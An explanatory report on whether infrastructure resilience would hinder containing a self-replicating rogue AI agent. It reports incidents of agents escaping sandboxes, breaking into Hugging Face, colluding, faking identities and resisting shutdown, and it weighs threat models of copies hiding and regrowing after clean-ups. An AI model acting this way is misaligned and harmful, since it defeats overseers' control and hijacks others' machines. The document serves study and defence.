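# Infrastructure resilience as an obstacle to containing rogue autonomous software

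## How the internet survives failures, and what a self-replicating agent is

Infrastructure resilience is the ability of computer networks and data centres to keep working when some of their parts fail. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s, mostly with accidents, overload and war in mind, and a broken cable or burnt-out server now rarely interrupts anyone's email. More recently, security researchers have begun to ask whether this resilience would also make it harder to stop an AI agent that copied itself from machine to machine without permission. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. People trying to stop a self-replicating agent would want certain parts of the infrastructure to fail and stay down, but engineers designed it to withstand failures and recover from them.

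Researchers disagree about how much infrastructure resilience would help a rogue agent. Understanding their disagreement requires some knowledge of how the infrastructure survives damage and what an agent needs to run on a new machine.

### Baran's distributed network

The theory goes back to Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack had destroyed many of them. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, so destroying the hub cuts off every station. A decentralised network, in Baran's use of the word, joins several such hubs, so it can survive the loss of one but perhaps not of a few. A distributed network has no hubs. Each station links to several neighbours, as in a fishing net,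 and can relay messages for any other station.

Baran measured survival by the share of stations that were both intact and still connected to the largest surviving group. He used a "redundancy level" to describe how many spare links a network had. A level-one network has just enough links to join all the stations, about one per station. A large square grid has level two, and at level three each station has about six neighbours. Baran simulated attacks on an 18-by-18 array of 324 stations, varying the chance that each station would be destroyed.

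Baran studied how many of the stations that survived an attack would be cut off because every route to them had been destroyed. At a redundancy level of about three, almost none were, even under very heavy attack, and adding more links helped little. The network withstood increasingly heavy attacks up to a certain point, then fell apart quickly. A distributed system under attack may therefore show few signs of weakening until shortly before it fails, which makes it hard to judge from the outside whether an effort to take it down is working.

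Baran's design relied on flexible routing as well as spare links. He also simulated a network in which each pair of stations had three separate routes, all fixed in advance, and it lost much of its capacity even when stations or links were only slightly unreliable. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose each route passes through ten relay stations and an attack destroys a tenth of all stations at random. A given route then survives with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so about 28% of the surviving pairs lose all three routes. In Baran's preferred design, each station chose the next step for every message using its own recent measurements of traffic, so a message could take any path that still existed. The network had no central control point for an enemy to attack. The Air Force never built it, but the internet, like Baran's design, cuts messages into small blocks and lets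 the machines along the way choose the route.

Baran's *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), an earlier version of the work, states that the benefit of extra parts grows exponentially only if they fail more or less independently. If each of three copies has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. This calculation no longer applies if the copies share a flaw, a power supply, or an owner who can switch them all off.

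### Redundancy, decentralisation and self-healing

Baran's design had three properties that today's infrastructure combines in varying proportions. They are easy to confuse, and a countermeasure that defeats one may not affect another.

Redundancy means having more copies of something than the job requires, so that losing one does not stop the work. A company that stores its customers' photographs usually keeps each picture in several data centres, so a fire in one of them does not destroy the only copy.

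Decentralisation means that no single machine or organisation controls the whole. In this ordinary sense of the word, Baran's distributed network is the most decentralised of the three layouts. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, including those of phone companies, universities and cloud providers. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and each chooses where to send traffic next. When an undersea cable breaks, the networks that used it withdraw the routes they can no longer offer, and their neighbours switch to other routes without central direction.

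A self-healing system detects and repairs its own faults without a person's help. Cloud customers commonly specify how many copies of a program they want running. Control software checks that this many are running and starts a replacement when a copy crashes, often on a different machine. It does this for every program on its list, including any that should not be there.

Each property can occur without the others. A firm that keeps three copies of its data under one administrator's password has redundancy without decentralisation, because anyone with the password can delete all three. Two independently managed networks joined by a single cable are decentralised but have no redundant link. The cloud system that restarts crashed programs heals itself but is centralised, since whoever controls it can stop every copy with one instruction. Baran's network healed itself only by finding new routes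 and could not rebuild a destroyed station, which software that copies itself comes closer to doing.

### What an agent needs in order to run

An AI agent has three main parts. The model weights are the large file of numbers that training produces, and whoever has the file can run the model. The harness is the ordinary software that lets the model take actions, such as running programs or opening web pages. The third part is hardware for inference, which means running the trained model to get output. For all but small models, this hardware is usually graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

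Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe how the parts work together in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early study from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the agents they built, the harness sends the model a text containing a goal and a description of the available actions. The model replies with text that names its next action. The harness carries out the action, adds the action and its result to the text, and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the agent finishes or gives up. The growing text holds the agent's record of what it has done, so a copy that is to continue the same task also needs the text, which is tiny compared with the weights.

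The parts can run on separate computers, and at AI companies they usually do. A reply to a 2026 forum post, *but have the weights left the server*, quotes a description of the usual arrangement, in which one server runs the model, a second runs the agent's loop, and a third executes the agent's code. An agent that gains complete control of the third server still has not reached its own weights, which are on the first.

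For a copy to work independently, the new machine must hold the weights, the harness and the supporting software that both rely on, and have enough memory and processing power to run inference at a useful speed. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment on an isolated network in which researchers checked, for each replication, whether the agent had placed its code on the target, installed the supporting software and started an independent replica. The model was small enough to run on a single GPU. Kinniment and colleagues set a broader standard, which they called autonomous replication and adaptation. Besides installing its own weights and harness on new systems, the agent had to be able to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, and change its approach when a plan failed. Their standard includes getting money and computing power because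 inference costs money for as long as it runs, so someone must pay for the computing power or the agent must steal it.

A copy can also be thinner, consisting of only a harness, which will run on almost any computer that can reach a model elsewhere. That model might be hosted and run only on its provider's machines. One commenter on *but have the weights left the server* worried about this case, in which the harness gets out and the weights stay where they are. The model might also run on another hijacked machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in the worm experiment, infected machines with GPUs could supply inference to later copies, which made the worm less dependent on any central service. A thin copy is easy to place but stops working when it loses access to inference. Who can shut down a copy depends heavily on whether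 it is thick or thin.

An ordinary worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help, has none of these needs. The Slammer worm, which spread around the world within minutes in January 2003, was 376 bytes long and fit in a single network packet. A modest AI model of seven billion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, about 37 million times as much. The file takes almost twenty minutes to transfer at 100 megabits per second. The largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, contain a trillion numbers or more and need a server with several GPUs. Slammer could run on any machine with the right flaw, but a full copy of an agent also needs a machine with enough capacity to hold it.

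A self-replicating agent is much larger than Slammer, but it can adapt its attack. Slammer carried one attack on one flaw in a Microsoft database product, so a machine whose owner had installed the fix was immune. An agent can examine each machine it meets and work out an attack for it. In the experiment that *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports, single attempts often failed, but the replicas kept returning to difficult targets until one of them succeeded. The disadvantage of size may also shrink. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) argues that the barriers to deployment "are not fixed", because smaller open-weight models are improving quickly and a capable system might substitute a cheaper model for its own. It is unclear whether the result would still be the same agent, though the distinction hardly matters to the owner of the infected machine.

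### Four events that people call escape

In 2026, people began using the word "escape" for several different events. The forum post *ai escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean*, written for readers who have never used an agent, says much of the confusion arises because people who hear that an AI has escaped imagine that it has copied itself to outside servers and is running there independently of its developer.

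The mildest event is an agent leaving its test environment. Developers run agents inside a sandbox, a virtual computer with restricted access to files and networks. An agent leaves the sandbox when it finds an unintended way to act on other systems. Breaking into another system is a different event, in which the agent gains access to a computer without the owner's permission. Both happened in July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One can happen without the other. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which an OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

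The model itself does not have to move in either event. The agent reaches further than before, but inference can keep running on the developer's hardware, in which case the developer can end the episode by stopping inference.

That changes when an agent's weights leave the developer's control. Someone may steal or leak them, or the agent may copy them out itself. In 2023, people leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model onto the open internet after Meta had shared them with selected researchers. No public report shows an agent taking weights from its own developer, although *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that leading agents have attempted it in controlled tests. An open-weight model requires no theft or leak, because its developer gives up control of the weights by releasing them. Kinniment and colleagues left the theft of weights out of their definition of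 replication because they wanted a standard that would still bound the risk if the weights had already got out some other way.

After the Hugging Face break-in, *but have the weights left the server* called on OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy of the model was running elsewhere. Several commenters thought a copy unlikely. They said that developers guard the servers that hold the weights far more closely than the ones where agents run code, partly by limiting how much data can flow out, and that a model normally has no access to its own weights. The poster agreed but replied that a safety-critical industry would still have to prove there was no copy. The separation of servers is a good reason to expect that the weights stayed put, but the demand for proof is also reasonable, because that argument relies on how such systems are usually built, and the agent had just broken out of a system built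 to hold it.

The most serious event, and the one the forum post's readers had in mind, is copies running where nobody responsible can stop them. There is no known instance of this outside a laboratory. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses slightly different categories but reaches the same conclusion, saying that breaking in and breaking out have happened and describing full escape as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

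These events need not all happen, or happen in order. If someone deliberately released an agent built on an open-weight model, uncontrolled copies might follow without a sandbox escape or theft of weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats deliberate release by people and replication on the agent's own initiative as separate threats. Both can produce a rogue agent, which in this report means an AI system acting on computers without the authorisation of anyone responsible for it, and the infected machines would need much the same cleaning in either case. A human sponsor makes some difference, because sponsors can supply money and new versions, and the police can arrest them. The word "rogue" implies nothing about motive. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was trying to get a good result on a cybersecurity test, and the security expert Alan Woodward said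 no when Scientific American asked him whether it had really been running amok.

### Containment and eradication

People who respond to break-ins distinguish containment, which means stopping further spread, from eradication, which means removing every working copy. For instance, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank IST, recounts that Hugging Face said it had detected and contained the agent inside its infrastructure. That claim covers only one company's systems and would not by itself establish whether something was still running elsewhere.

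Containment depends on how many further working copies each copy sets up, on average, before somebody removes it. The population grows if that average is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Defenders can therefore make progress without finding every copy, by fixing the flaws the agent uses or making each new machine harder to reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists several measures that break the paths along which an adaptive worm spreads: dividing a network into sealed segments, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching. These measures contain the worm but don't necessarily remove it. A copy on an isolated machine can keep running, and it can spread again if someone reconnects the machine too early.

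Eradicating an agent means removing every copy, which is difficult even when each removal is very likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 copies exist and a clean-up removes each one with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and one survivor that can still replicate could start the spread again. Baran hoped that an enemy would face "the price of destroying n of n stations", and defenders who insist on eradication are in that enemy's position. They are somewhat worse off, because a station cut off from the main group was useless to Baran, whose network was for communication, while a cut-off copy of an agent still counts as a copy. Breaking a population of agents into isolated fragments would be a success by Baran's measure, and might contain them very well, but it would not remove any copies.

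However, the calculation assumes that copies fail independently, and here Baran's condition from 1962 helps the defenders. If all 1,000 are thin copies that call the same hosted model, the provider can disable them together. If they all take orders from one server, seizing it may leave them installed but idle. A resource that the software needs and that someone can cut off is a chokepoint, and extra copies don't protect the software against losing it.

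An agent does not become as resilient as the infrastructure simply by running on it. A cloud provider's redundancy is designed for accidents and may keep a customer's program running through fires and power cuts, but the provider can still stop the program immediately by closing the account. To benefit from decentralisation, the agent would have to spread across systems belonging to many owners who do not coordinate with each other. Self-healing would help it only if the repair software was configured to restore the agent, or if the agent's copies replaced one another.

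These properties also help defenders. A company whose service runs in several data centres can disconnect and wipe one of them without going out of business, while a company with a single server may hesitate to do so. The internet's resilience is therefore not enough to show that a rogue agent would be hard to stop. That depends mainly on which of the three properties (redundancy, decentralisation or self-healing) would protect a self-replicating agent, and from which countermeasure.

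## The case that a dispersed agent could not be shut down

Some people who study rogue agents think that once one had spread widely enough, nobody could remove it. Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, a group that tests what AI systems can do and whether they let people turn them off. According to Landymore, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Ladish told the Guardian in May 2026 that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because such an agent could take its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers around the world.

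Some people who hold this view accept that a shutdown might be physically possible. In The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, a podcast interview, Ladish said that stopping an agent on a million computers might require shutting down the internet, which was "maybe doable" but "pretty terrifying". Ladish accepted that the developer of the models in Palisade's earlier tests could just switch them off in its data centre. The claim is therefore about more capable agents, and about the harm a shutdown would cause.

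### From complete copies to a lasting population

The argument starts with thick copies, which include the weights and need nothing further from the copies that made them. Defenders who find the machine where the outbreak began can wipe it, but this does no more good than wiping any other infected machine, because no central machine controls the population.

The copies would also sit on machines with many different owners, in many countries. Min's *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* describes a Palisade test in which a chain of copies ran through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked whom anyone would call in such a case, who would have jurisdiction, and whether they could reach the machines. A court can usually give orders only to people and companies within its own country's reach.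 A hosting company may want evidence before it wipes a customer's server, and the owner of a computer in a spare room may never learn that there is a problem. Defenders would need all these people to cooperate in removing copies that the agent had installed without permission.

On this view, a dispersed agent would therefore have no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly says of powerful AI systems in general that companies could turn off individual servers, but there is "no single plug to pull" because the systems run across many computers. The number of owners matters more here than the number of computers. A company can shut down all its own servers, however many it has, but nobody could order ten thousand separate owners to do the same.

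*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. The paper considers a fairly favourable case, in which the system is moderately dangerous and the authorities can identify its hardware. One obstacle it describes is backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. The finding concerns what governments could compel, and private companies could still act faster voluntarily. Compulsion would presumably be even slower if the hardware were hidden and spread across thirty countries.

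*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie and Gedeon, 2024), a forum post, argues against shutting down the whole internet, although doing so would get round the problem of many owners, at least for a while. The world's logistics depend on the internet, the post argues, so a long shutdown would gradually starve the cities. The shutdown might also fail, because an agent could lie dormant on local computers until the network came back. Restarting every machine at the large cloud providers would fail for the same reason.

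Segerie and Gedeon wrote that the agent "only needs to persist in one place to spread again", and that people would already have shared the original model so widely that nobody could delete it. If the agent used an open-weight model, defenders could remove every running copy and still leave the weights on thousands of hard disks, where anybody could use them to rebuild the agent. However, rebuilding it would take a person with a motive, whereas a missed copy could start spreading again by itself.

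### Why partial success might not last

If survivors can multiply, even a very thorough clean-up may gain little time. If 10,000 copies exist and the population doubles every week (an illustrative rate), a clean-up that removes 99% of them leaves 100, which grow back to 10,000 in log₂(100), or about 6.6, weeks. Removing 99.9% leaves ten copies, and recovery takes about ten weeks. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1/*s*), where *s* is the share of copies that survive. Cutting the number of survivors to a tenth, which may be far more difficult, therefore adds only 3.3 doubling times. Several botnets have come back after large takedowns, so the worry has some basis in experience with ordinary malicious software.

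By the same arithmetic, repeating the 99% clean-up every six weeks would shrink the population by about a third per round and eventually eliminate it, while repeating it every seven weeks would let the population grow by more than a quarter per round. For regrowth to make an agent permanent, as the pessimists argue, defenders must therefore be unable to repeat their success quickly enough, or later clean-ups must work less well than the first.

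Segerie and Gedeon cite natural selection as a reason to expect the latter. Copies that are harder to find are more likely to survive a clean-up, and if their descendants inherit the traits that hid them, later generations will be harder to find as well. The post mentions a simulation of evolution in which digital organisms learned to play dead to avoid elimination. An agent might also adapt without selection, by working out what had gone wrong and changing its methods. But selection would have very little effect on exact copies of the same weights and harness, so this part of the argument depends on agents that can alter themselves, or at least alter their behaviour and pass the change on.

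The argument depends most on the claim that any surviving copy can start again. Smuggling rings also operate in many countries and have no off switch, but police can still do them lasting damage because the remaining members can't produce a trained replacement for each one arrested. If the agent couldn't regrow, removing its copies from scattered machines would be slow and expensive, but every machine cleaned would be progress. To regrow, a survivor needs a complete copy of itself and new machines that it can still break into or rent, after an outbreak that has put defenders on alert and probably revealed how it got in the first time.

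### Survival and scale

An agent that nobody can remove isn't necessarily a catastrophe. Segerie and Gedeon thought the number of copies would probably level off, and the agent would persist much like an endemic virus. They reasoned that if a GPU rents for a dollar an hour and an agent can reliably earn more than that with it, the surplus pays for more copies, and the population can grow roughly exponentially until it runs short of work or hardware. If the agent can't cover its rent, it must steal computing power or its population will shrink.

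Segerie and Gedeon were alarmed because they thought almost nobody was preparing. The large AI companies tested their models for the ability to replicate, but hardly anyone in politics would discuss limits on open-weight models, and most people in charge hadn't heard of the danger. Segerie and Gedeon thought capable agents might arrive in six months or five years, and they called for a nonproliferation treaty before then. At the time, GPT-4 with a simple harness could do only a few of the tasks METR used to test for autonomous replication, and not reliably.

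The post estimates a 60% chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control, given an agent with what it calls full adaptation. Full adaptation includes the ability to hide successfully and to resist shutdown, so the estimate assumes that the agent can't be shut down and concerns how badly things would go afterwards. The authors were much less worried about less capable agents. They thought early versions would probably be "very dumb" and that people could stop them if they caused enough disruption, although they were unsure how competently society would respond.

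METR described the danger in more detail in November 2024 in its rogue replication threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. First, a model is stolen, leaked or deliberately released, or gets out of its developer's control through its own actions. Agents built on the model then make money, for example by fraud, and buy computing power to run more agents. They avoid being shut down as their population grows, and eventually there are enough of them to do large-scale damage.

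METR imagined the agents avoiding shutdown by running on many hidden clusters of computers, which it judged would be impractical for authorities to shut down. This argument is more careful than the forum post's because it depends on the hardware being hard to find and doesn't require every copy to be indestructible. However, METR was judging agents that did not exist in 2024, and it assumed they would be good at hiding.

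METR's staff disagreed over whether such agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, and the organisation gave the threat lower priority. Its position in 2024 is best read as accepting that the agents could persist but doubting how much harm would follow. Governments and companies might shut the agents out of nearly all the world's supply of advanced chips and still fail to find the last few clusters. The remaining agents would then have to choose between growing and staying hidden, because running more computers and moving more money would make them easier to notice.

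In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish suggested that even a few thousand copies, free of the monitoring that AI companies apply to their own systems, might be enough to plan together, for instance to break back into an AI company and take over its much larger computers. In this scenario, the hidden copies wouldn't need to compete with legitimate users for chips, because their role would be to plan. But the agents would need long-term strategic aims, and Ladish attributes the resistance to shutdown in Palisade's own tests mainly to a strong drive to finish the task at hand.

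### Amodei's botnet warning

The view reached a much larger audience in September 2026 through *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei argued that the industry should slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. One of his two reasons was the Hugging Face break-in that July. He wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was small, but he thought a swarm with the same disposition and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe.

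Because those abilities are improving so fast, Amodei worried that a more capable swarm might seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six months to a year, or between March and September 2027. He wrote that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and more later if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He raised this as a possibility and did not predict that it would happen.

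Amodei's warning about a botnet is less specific than it sounds, because a botnet need not consist of complete copies of the agent. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) explains his botnet as a network of AI bots linked together with malware. The term usually means a network of hijacked devices, most of which, such as home routers and cameras, could never run a large model. Agents on a limited number of powerful machines might control millions of such devices. Defenders could then concentrate on the powerful machines, and the argument from complete copies would apply only to those. If every device in the botnet ran a working agent, the problem would be far worse, but the agent would also need far more hardware.

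The July incident is better evidence of how agents behave than of how hard they are to remove. Vishal Misra, a computing professor quoted by Ortutay, said that the agents did exactly what they had been trained to do, and that the sandboxes' security was "extremely lax". Even if Misra is right about their training, a swarm that does harm while pursuing its assigned task would be no easier to remove than one with its own aims. But breaking out of a poorly secured sandbox is weak evidence that agents could keep control of machines whose owners were trying to get them back, which a persistent botnet would have to do.

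### What the argument takes for granted

Three assumptions run through all these versions, and each is open to question.

One assumption is that copying works reliably, since a copy that fails to start doesn't add to the population. Palisade's and Anthropic's experiments are relevant to this, though Min notes that Palisade deliberately planted security flaws in its target machines. It is unclear how often an agent would succeed against defended machines, or how many working copies it would make before somebody removed it.

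The case also depends on suitable machines being plentiful. Ladish often compares GPUs to food for an AI, and if all computing power is food, a rogue agent would have plenty available. Labenz pointed out that humans need only things that are relatively abundant in nature, yet he doubted that he would last long in the wild without clothes or shelter. Similarly, there may be plenty of GPUs in the world but few that an agent could use for weeks without the owner noticing the missing capacity or the electricity bill. A small model could run on many more machines than a large one, but it may be too weak to defend itself.

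The pessimists also assume that defenders act on one machine at a time. In the regrowth calculation, defenders remove copies individually and miss some, and having many owners matters most if each must be persuaded separately. Yet a single company can sometimes reach a vast number of machines at once. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. This was an accident and did great harm, but the update reached computers belonging to many owners in many countries without the firm having to contact each owner first. Whether defenders could use the same kind of reach against a rogue agent would depend on what its copies had in common.

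## The case that it could be found and stopped

Many computer scientists and security specialists doubt these assumptions and think the alarm is premature or exaggerated. They argue that a rogue agent can't yet spread on its own, that somebody would notice if it did, and that defenders could then stop it. These are three separate claims, though they are often treated as one.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely anytime soon because so few computers could run the strongest models. But he largely agrees with the pessimists about what would happen after an agent began to spread. He said that if a model could replicate on other systems, "things can get really out of hand", with copies appearing in Russia, beyond anyone's reach, while people shut them down elsewhere.

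### Whether it could happen yet

The most common reason for thinking that a rogue model couldn't copy itself is its size. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, five trillion parameters take up ten terabytes, which would take more than nine days to send at 100 megabits per second. The copy would then need a data centre to run in. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert, Watkins, who said it was "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself.

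The pessimists reply that a rogue agent could use a smaller model. Palisade's chain of copies across four countries used one with 27 billion parameters, and successful hops averaged about 50 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months from replicating on smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

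Their experiments also show why the sceptics aren't persuaded. A 26-billion-parameter model ran split across 15 television boxes but produced only about one word every three seconds. In a separate test on simulated devices, the only open-weight model that completed the whole copying process was GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. No open-weight model was both small enough to run on the devices and capable enough to complete the copying.

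Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. An agent might not need to fit on a television box, either. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of linked computers that no authority is monitoring. This is a better answer to the argument from size, because there are many more such clusters than giant data centres. However, their owners pay for the hardware and might notice someone else using it.

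Sceptics also doubt that agents are competent enough to survive unaided. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles, and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But it said that the length of task agents could handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.7-fold in the ten months since the report. The finding about obstacles already seems out of date after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts METR's finding that 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. But they used hardware that OpenAI was paying for, so the attack is little evidence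 of whether they could have obtained their own.

### Whether the tests and incidents prove much

Many critics object more to the evidence for the prediction than to the prediction itself. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said that environments such as those in Palisade's tests were often "like soft jelly". Landymore reports that O'Reilly thought the research valuable but expected the results to look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

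Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized Anthropic's October post more sharply, calling it an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". In comments that appear in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. He is right, but Zhou and Freeman had written about something that might be months away. Anthropic sells AI models and might benefit if people think they are powerful, which is a good reason to check its claims but doesn't show whether they are wrong.

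Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, had more specific complaints. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left the target machines accessible without a password. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said that even so it had failed to demonstrate what the headline suggested. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections.

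The complaint about passwords is sound, and Anthropic had partly anticipated it by describing the result in its post as an upper bound on success in the real world. A test with unlocked machines can show whether an agent is able to set up a copy once it gets in, but not whether it would get in. The instruction to spread matters less. A test in which an agent is told to replicate provides very little evidence about whether it would decide to replicate by itself. But a criminal who released an agent on purpose would give it the same instruction, so for that threat the test is realistic in this respect.

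Critics blame human decisions for the incidents of 2026, which happened outside any planned test of replication. Vishal Misra, who blamed lax sandboxes for the July incident, told Ortutay that the agents communicated because their training rewarded it, and that no security engineer would have let such a system run. On this account, the agents were following goals that humans had given them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the break-in negligence rather than a case of a super-capable AI going rogue.

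Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described how an agent with an ordinary assigned goal might still escape its developer's control. If breaking rules helped it finish its task, it could arrange to run on another company's computers, where its developer could no longer turn it off. Having a goal assigned by humans is therefore not much protection. The diagnosis of negligence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the negligent party was a leading AI company, and an agent looking for machines to occupy could choose the worst-defended ones.

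Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a position between the two camps. Ji thought it reasonable to consider whether AI models might spread autonomously, given the incidents of the previous three months, but warned against treating this as a prediction. Ji told Reuters that nobody yet knows how likely it is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". That seems about right given the evidence so far, which shows agents performing most of the steps under favourable conditions but reveals little about how they would perform under unfavourable ones.

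The claim that it can't happen yet could be true even if the pessimists are right about everything else. Ladish and Amodei both warned about agents more capable than today's. Someone could expect such agents to be five years away and still believe that nobody could remove one once it arrived.

### Whether anyone would notice

A large agent that copied itself would leave evidence. Live Science reports that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Renting computers instead would bring the agent to the attention of providers, who can check who their customers are and how they pay. Commenters on Segerie and Gedeon's forum post added that a larger operation is easier to detect, because more agents doing more work leave more traces. One thought it would be hard to stop rogue agents from earning money through crime but relatively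 easy to stop them from spending it on computing power.

The more copies an agent makes of itself, the sooner somebody is likely to spot one. Suppose its population doubles every three days, in line with the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman suggest, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being spotted on any given day, independently of the others. There is then an even chance that somebody has spotted at least one by the time there are about 160 copies, roughly three weeks after the first. An agent that stopped at ten copies would have an even chance of going unnoticed for about ten weeks, but it would give up most of what it could do with more copies.

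The calculation is less favourable to defenders if one method of hiding works equally well for every copy, since the copies would then tend to go unnoticed together. It also covers only the first discovery. When somebody finds one of 160 copies, the other 159 are still running, although examining the first should make the rest easier to find.

Two incidents described by Techdirt suggest how misbehaving agents get noticed. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute's security alert first went off because the agent had used an anonymity network to get round restrictions. In the second incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it told the public. If so, people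 outside the company who might have needed to act did not find out during that time. Both cases involved agents that started out in a test or on a developer's own systems, where somebody had reason to watch them. Defenders could expect less help from the owner of a hijacked television box.

Aguirre doubts that providers and owners would offer much protection. An agent might be a paying customer that the provider doesn't want to cut off, or it might be running at the expense of people who "just don't know that you're there". Authorities would also have difficulty telling how many people held the weights. According to *The Closing Window*, verifying that nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult even if only a limited group had received them.

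The sceptics are probably right that people would notice a large outbreak. This conflicts with METR's 2024 scenario, in which agents avoided shutdown by hiding, only if people would also find the hidden clusters. A widely dispersed agent could still be hard to remove, because people might know about it and be unable to reach the machines it was on.

### Whether noticing would be enough

The sceptics' most ambitious claim is that defenders could stop an agent they knew about. Defenders have dealt with worms for decades, and an AI worm would probably give them more time than Slammer, which spread in minutes. An agent that doubled every three days would need about 60 days to grow from one copy to a million, and defenders could use that time to study it, fix the flaws it relied on and block its traffic. They could also use AI to find intrusions and write repairs. One commenter on Segerie and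 Gedeon's post stressed that rogue copies would constantly be fighting off human attempts to detect and shut them down. The reply conceded that any such defence would slow the agent "a lot".

However, defences that worked against earlier worms might not work as well against this one. Every copy of Slammer behaved identically, so network operators could hold it back by blocking one distinctive kind of traffic. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Reuters that a worm able to improvise ways of hijacking devices was a troubling prospect and might be difficult to contain if it didn't rely on a central service. Ortutay notes that a company like Google could strengthen its defences, but that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to do so.

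Whether 60 days is a long time depends on how quickly defenders find and clean each infected machine. If the population doubles every three days when nobody interferes, each copy makes about (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.23 new copies per day, or one every 4.3 days. The population shrinks if defenders remove copies in less than 4.3 days on average. If they take longer, it keeps growing unless they also make it harder for the agent to get into new machines. Companies with good monitoring might manage four days, but most households probably wouldn't, so defenders would have to rely on measures that protect many machines at once, such as an automatic update or a filter that an internet provider applies for all its customers.

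*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues the opposite, that shutting down servers stops working once an AI can reliably replicate on its own. This is too strong as a general claim, because even an agent that copied itself reliably could die out if defenders cleaned machines fast enough or cut off a chokepoint. The claim is more plausible if "reliable" means the agent can keep finding new machines while people try to stop it, but then it assumes most of what the sceptics dispute.

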